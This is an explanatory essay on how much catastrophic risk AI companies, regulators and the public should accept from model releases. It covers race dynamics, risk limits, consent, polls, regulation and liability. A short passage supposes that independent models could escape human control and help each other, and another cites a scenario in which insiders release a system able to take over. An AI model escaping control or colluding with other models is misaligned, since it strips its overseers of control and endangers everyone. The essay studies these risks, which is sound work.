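Anthropic mainly argues that one careful company cannot keep the world safe. If it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone unless regulators act.

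An example shows why this argument is both persuasive and dangerous. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and a filter would cost each company's users $1 billion. If either model lacks the filter, attackers will use that one, and the yearly chance of the million-death epidemic will be 0.2%. If both have it, the chance will fall to 0.1%, which prevents 1,000 expected deaths, worth $10 billion at $10 million a life.

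If only one company adds the filter, it costs that company's users $1 billion and saves nobody. If both add it, the world gains $8 billion after costs. Each company can therefore correctly calculate that its own filter is useless while its rival has none, but if both leave it out for that reason, the world misses the $8 billion gain.

In the same example, if the first company's filter persuades the second to add one, the world gains a further $9 billion. Acting alone is therefore worthwhile if the first company thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will follow. Deciding against a safeguard may also discourage rivals from adopting one. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a safety commitment if Anthropic cannot.

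Real attackers may not switch models as easily as the example assumes. According to Williams and colleagues, a company that copies a rival's weaker safeguards leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, since one model may be strong where the other is weak.

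The assumption is even worse for loss of control, because a rival's dangerous model does not make a second one harmless. If each has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. The models might also help each other. Harm from bad medical advice would grow too, because more people would be using a poorly protected model.

The company must also establish that its rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that copying them would not raise the total risk. Companies keep many of their safeguards secret, and even a company's own model is hard to judge, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. A company that wants to cut costs also has an incentive to overestimate its rival's abilities and underestimate its safeguards.

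Williams and colleagues compare the problem to someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise each could use the others' negligence as an excuse.

Competitors can also try to act together. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the frontier companies had signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier. In the two-company example, it would be enough for each company to agree to keep its filter as long as the other does, provided each can check that the other has kept its own.

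### An absolute limit and a marginal one

A combined rule would require a release to pass two tests. The absolute test would limit the total risk from all of a company's models, including those it uses only in-house, and would count that risk as if rivals' models did not exist. A release would pass the marginal test if its benefits outweighed the risk it adds to the world as it is, including rivals' models.

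Suppose a regulator allowed AI to add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of the million-death epidemic, compared with a world without AI. That is 100 expected deaths a year. If the regulator divided this allowance equally among five companies, each could add 1 in 50,000. The release in the baseline table would exceed its company's share because it adds 1 in 1,000 compared with a world without AI, although it adds only 1 in 100,000 compared with a world that already has the rival's model. The company could release it after adding safeguards that removed 98% of the 1-in-1,000 added risk, if its other models used none of the allowance.

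The marginal test would stop a company from using its risk allowance on a trivial release. A small upgrade might add only a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, well within the limit. But that still means ten expected deaths, valued at $100 million, so the company should not release the upgrade if it is worth only $50 million to users.

European transport regulators compare new systems with existing ones to keep safety from declining. Under the French principle GAMAB, which Williams and colleagues translate as "globally at least as good", a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Each safer system therefore raises the standard for the next, whereas a clause about careless rivals can lower it. Anthropic's policy includes a softer version, under which the company will make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better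 and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, but will not necessarily delay a release.

The absolute limit has a drawback if only some companies obey it. A company that withheld the model in the baseline table would prevent only ten expected deaths while its rival's model remained available, and its users might lose billions of dollars in benefits. A regulator could avoid much of this loss by applying the limit to every company. Without a regulator, a company could allow itself exceptions but require itself to publish its reasons and get approval from people outside its management, much as Anthropic does when it relies heavily on marginal risk. Anthropic's reports must discuss the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and compare it with rivals' when that comparison is part of the argument, but its policy sets no numerical limit on absolute or marginal risk.

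## Who is entitled to accept the risk on behalf of everyone?

A company that counts only its owners' money would accept far more risk than the people exposed to it would, because the owners cannot lose more than the company is worth.

Take the invented flagship model that is worth $100 billion more to its users than existing models. Suppose the company keeps $20 billion of this as profit and, like Anthropic in November 2026, is worth $1.5 trillion. If a catastrophe bankrupted the company, its owners would lose $1.5 trillion, so their break-even probability is

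p* = 20/(20 + 1,500) = 1.3%.

For the whole world, the break-even probability of killing everyone was 1 in 800,000. The owners' limit is about 10,000 times as high, and a release at that limit would mean 105 million expected deaths.

The gap depends on the size of the disaster. The table values each life at $10 million and assumes that the company pays for all the harm it causes until its money runs out.

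| Deaths | Loss to the world | Break-even for the world | Break-even for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100 billion | 50% | 17% |
| 100,000 | $1 trillion | 9% | 2% |
| 1 million | $10 trillion | 1% | 1.3% |
| 8 billion | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 800,000 | 1.3% |

For the smaller disasters, the owners should be more cautious than the world, because they would pay for all the damage but keep only a fifth of the benefit. For disasters that kill more than about 750,000 people, they have too little reason to be cautious. If nobody could prove that the model had contributed to a disaster, the owners would lose only customers and reputation, and their limit would be higher in every row.

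The same gap affects spending on safety. Suppose the model carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone, and a $1 billion filter would halve it. The filter is worth $40 billion to the world but saves the owners an expected $750,000. Customers won't pay for it either, since it is worth only $5 to each person on Earth. Matheny, in a 2007 passage quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), calls extinction risks "market failures" for this reason.

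Executives would die in an extinction too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But a purely selfish executive would count only their own death, and some people accept a 1% chance of death to climb a mountain.

### The most optimistic company decides

Companies that cared only about the common good could still release models too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several parties can each take a step that affects everyone, the party with the highest estimate of the step's value decides for all of them.

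Suppose that publishing the weights of a certain kind of model would cost the world $10 billion on balance, and that five companies could each do it. They estimate the net value at −$25 billion, −$15 billion, −$10 billion, −$5 billion and +$5 billion. The average estimate is right, and four of the companies decide not to publish, but the fifth publishes because its own estimate is positive.

In the general model, each of N parties sees the true value plus a random error. If each has a chance q of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, the same formula as for a risk repeated over many releases. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 billion, q is 16% in this example, and the chance of a harmful release is 50% with four companies, 58% with five and 82% with ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased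 towards optimism, but real companies that profit from a release are probably both.

The calculation assumes the companies make mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same faulty test, they would be wrong together, and the chance would fall back towards 16%. The calculation also fits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because one company's published weights give everybody the dangerous ability, whatever the other four decide.

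Bostrom and colleagues give an older case from Australia, where many people could have introduced wild rabbits and one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which each party becomes less willing to act alone. The parties can share their evidence first. If they still disagree, or cannot talk, each can adjust its estimate on the assumption that everyone else's is lower. Bidders at auctions make a similar adjustment, because the winner has probably overestimated the value of the prize. If the true values of possible releases average zero and vary about as much as the errors do, each of four companies should act only when its estimate is above one standard deviation. In the example, each would need an estimated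 net benefit of at least $10 billion, instead of anything above zero.

The reverse problem occurs when any one of several parties can block a step. The most pessimistic party then decides, and good projects fail. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example.

### Eight billion vetoes

A surgeon explains the risks of an operation and goes ahead only if the patient agrees. Häggström finds that this kind of informed consent does not transfer well to releasing an AI model, because if Sam Altman needed it from everyone whose life a new model might endanger, a single refusal would stop the release.

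A rule requiring everyone's consent would almost certainly block a beneficial release, even if people had near-perfect judgement. If each of eight billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be about 1 in 3,000. Häggström writes that such a rule would stop the technological progress that made people rich. But he also cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks anything weaker should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". People who decline to use a model still live with the effects of other people using it.

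The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* distinguishes actual consent from hypothetical consent. Philosophers have tried replacing actual consent with hypothetical consent by asking whether people would agree to a rule under fair conditions. For example, most people might agree to let everyone drive, because each person gains more from driving than they lose from other drivers.

An AI release may not pass that test. The hypothetical flagship model brings an average benefit of $12.50 to each person on Earth, and a one-in-a-million risk of death costs each person $10, so the average person gains. A farmer who gets no direct or indirect benefit from the model still bears the $10 cost. The company could compensate people like the farmer, but a cost-benefit test does not require it to.

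Häggström asks instead for collective consent through democracy. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it, and in August 2025 he thought neither condition was met. He adds that people deserve a say even if AI never causes a catastrophe, because it would still disrupt every part of the labour market.

However, societies have accepted most technologies without asking for the public's consent. No country held a referendum before people began using electricity, cars or the internet. Refusing to release a model also affects people who have not agreed to it, such as patients the model would have saved. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, points out that an overly cautious civilisation might block the technology it needs to escape extinction from another cause.

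These are good arguments against requiring a vote on every release, but weaker ones for leaving the decision to companies. Agencies usually approve drugs and aircraft without a public vote, but elected legislatures created those agencies. Cars and electricity also spread slowly enough for governments to add safety rules after the first deaths, but no government could do that after human extinction. And many people think that exposing someone to a new danger needs more justification than failing to provide a new benefit.

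Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so American voters could not consent to the risk on behalf of everyone else, even by a landslide.

### What people say they would accept

Surveys offer a rough idea of how people would vote. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues asked 933 Australians directly about how much risk they would accept, in the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes three of the results:

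- Half would not accept even a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support a delay of even 50 years.
- 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about one in 30 million per flight.

The first answer is far more cautious than Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation, which would allow a risk of up to 33% for 20 extra years. Half of the respondents refused a 1% risk, even though the offer also included a solution to climate change. Those who refused may care about their children or about humanity's survival, or they may doubt that anyone would deliver the promised benefits.

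The answers also depend heavily on the question. The aviation standard is 300,000 times stricter than a 1% risk. Since 94% chose the aviation standard and only half ruled out a 1% risk, at least 44% must have chosen the aviation standard without ruling out a 1% risk. The aviation question uses a familiar standard, while the other involves large rewards. A pollster would probably also get different answers by describing the same 1% risk as 80 million expected deaths than by describing it as a gamble that raises average remaining life from 40 years to 59.

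All of these questions concern AI as a whole. Noetel's ratio of 4,000 compares aviation with forecasts for all AI, so it does not measure the danger of any one model. Half of the Australians would not accept a total risk of 1% over ten years. If people did accept that total, and there were 30 releases a year, each release could carry a risk of about 1 in 30,000.

American polls mostly ask about worry or policy. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Public First, polling online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, found that 43% would let the United States fall behind other countries to make AI safer, while 37% would take the risk to stay ahead. In the same poll, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced systems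 and 31% favoured continuing, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, a position that does not fit a choice between pausing and continuing. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in another study, shortly before the November elections, more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

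Even people with a firm limit need an estimate of the actual risk, and their estimates can change quickly. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled a Harvard audience before and after an event where Soares spoke for 13 minutes on the danger of extinction, then discussed it with Kestin, who raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

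The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and was already unusually worried. In a 2023 study that Mandel cites, 912 college graduates put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. A voter who would accept a 5% risk would allow AI development based on the graduates' estimate but forbid it based on the audience's. Polls can show that the public wants much more caution, but not exactly how much risk it would accept.

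### Utilitarians inside the companies

If the public is more cautious than the companies, the moral views of the people who work at those companies matter too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarian reasoning among AI developers is dangerous. Total utilitarians want to maximise the total wellbeing of all beings that can feel, and give no special weight to humans. If AI systems could get far more pleasure than people from the same resources, total utilitarianism would imply that the AI systems should have them, even if humans died out.

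Hendrycks thinks some of these employees might accept a risk of extinction for the chance of an enormous amount of wellbeing, though he does not claim that they want extinction. In his example, the public votes to keep humans in charge, but utilitarians who believe AI would rule better release a system capable of taking over. He calls their influence an "insider threat" and "profoundly undemocratic".

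The break-even risk depends heavily on whose wellbeing counts. Suppose someone values the world without a release at 100, a release that goes well at 1,000, and a future of happy AI systems with no humans at 900. The release is then worth at least 900 whatever the probability of human extinction, so no risk is too high. Someone with the same other values who puts the future without humans at zero should refuse any risk above 90%, and that limit falls if the benefit is smaller.

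Hendrycks's evidence about motives is weaker than his argument. He relies partly on senior staff's personal ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, but such ties don't show what anyone would do. He also cites Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. According to openparliament.ca, David Krueger, another AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry "want to see humanity replaced by AI", but he also named as motives the desire for money and the belief that somebody else would build it anyway.

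Utilitarians have several replies. An AI that escaped human control might pursue goals that include nobody's wellbeing, so a utilitarian has as much reason as anyone to prevent its escape. Many effective altruists have spent years warning about extinction. A utilitarian who counts 10¹⁶ future people would accept far less risk than someone who counts only people alive today. An unpopular conclusion doesn't prove impartiality wrong, since slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality implies.

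Expected-risk reasoning does not require utilitarianism. A company can count only human lives, or treat extinction as far worse than the deaths it involves. But somebody has to choose what goes into B and L, and Hendrycks has a strong case that a company's staff should not privately make that choice for everyone.

### Who would set the level under the law

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. So far, governments have mostly asked companies to set them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Each company could choose its own thresholds and could define them by a model's abilities instead of its risk.

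The European Union's AI Act requires safety measures for the most powerful general-purpose models to reflect the severity and probability of the risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must write down their criteria for accepting risk. For each major risk, they normally define tiers based on what a model can do, explain why the risk is acceptable below a certain tier, and leave a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge each risk, and the total, to be acceptable. Judging the total goes beyond the companies' own frameworks, which mostly examine one danger at a time. But the code sets no maximum probability, so each company proposes its own level, and the Commission's AI Office can challenge its reasoning.

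By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Who would decide what risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
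| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Mostly the company, unless the government blocks the model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval needed before an advanced model's release | The regulator, each time it approves or refuses a model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | The regulator, and courts when they award damages |

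Under the MONITOR Act, an official who approved a model would be accepting its risk on the public's behalf, with or without stating a number. People blame a regulator for allowing a disaster but rarely for delaying a cure, so a regulator may set the limit on acceptable risk too low.

A national regulator may also set the threshold too high for everyone else. If American officials counted only the 340 million Americans, who receive half of the flagship model's $100 billion benefit, they would put the loss from extinction at $3.4 quadrillion. Their break-even probability would be 1 in 68,000, about 12 times the figure for the whole world. An international body could count everybody, but if each member had a veto, the most pessimistic government would in effect set the threshold.

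### Making companies pay for the worst cases

Under liability, a company decides whether to release its model but must pay for the harm the model causes. If it expects to pay for every death, it has a reason to buy every filter that costs less than the harm the filter would prevent. This works as long as the company can pay and the victims can show that its model contributed to the harm.

Neither condition is likely to hold in a catastrophe. A company worth $1.5 trillion could pay for only 15% of the loss from an epidemic that killed a million people, and after human extinction there would be nobody to sue.

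Compulsory insurance can help with the moderately large cases. Gabriel Weil's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers choose their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest, and that requiring developers to carry liability insurance would give insurers a financial stake in assessing risk accurately. An insurer that underestimated the danger would lose money, while an auditor that did so might win more clients. Insurers could estimate losses using the hypothetical disasters that Carpenter wants them to price.

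But an insurer also limits what it will pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to the million-death epidemic, which means $1 billion of expected harm. If the policy pays at most $50 billion, the insurer's expected cost is only $5 million, so the premium might reflect just 0.5% of the expected harm. American nuclear law has the same weakness. Plant operators must buy insurance and, after a major accident, contribute to a shared fund, but their liability ends at the roughly $16 billion these provide together.

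Courts could make companies pay for part of the uninsured risk by awarding extra damages after smaller accidents, as Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Suppose a model helps someone cause an outbreak that kills 100 people, a loss of $1 billion, and the court finds a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would have killed a million. The court could award as much as $10 billion more for that risk. A company that expected such judgments would have a reason to prevent catastrophes it could never pay for. The method fails if no smaller accident comes before the catastrophe, and it requires courts to estimate the kind of probability that experts dispute.

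A government could instead charge a fee before release equal to the expected harm. For the epidemic risk, the fee would be $1 billion, whether or not the epidemic happened. A company that kept $20 billion in profit would pay it and release the model. If the model also carried a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone, the fee would rise by $80 billion, and the company would have to make the model safer or leave it unreleased. It might then withhold a model whose $100 billion benefit exceeds the $81 billion expected harm, because it keeps only $20 billion of that benefit. The government could avoid this by paying the company for some of the benefit to others. It would still need its own estimate of the risk, because the company would save $80 million for every one-in-a-billion reduction in the estimated risk of killing everyone.
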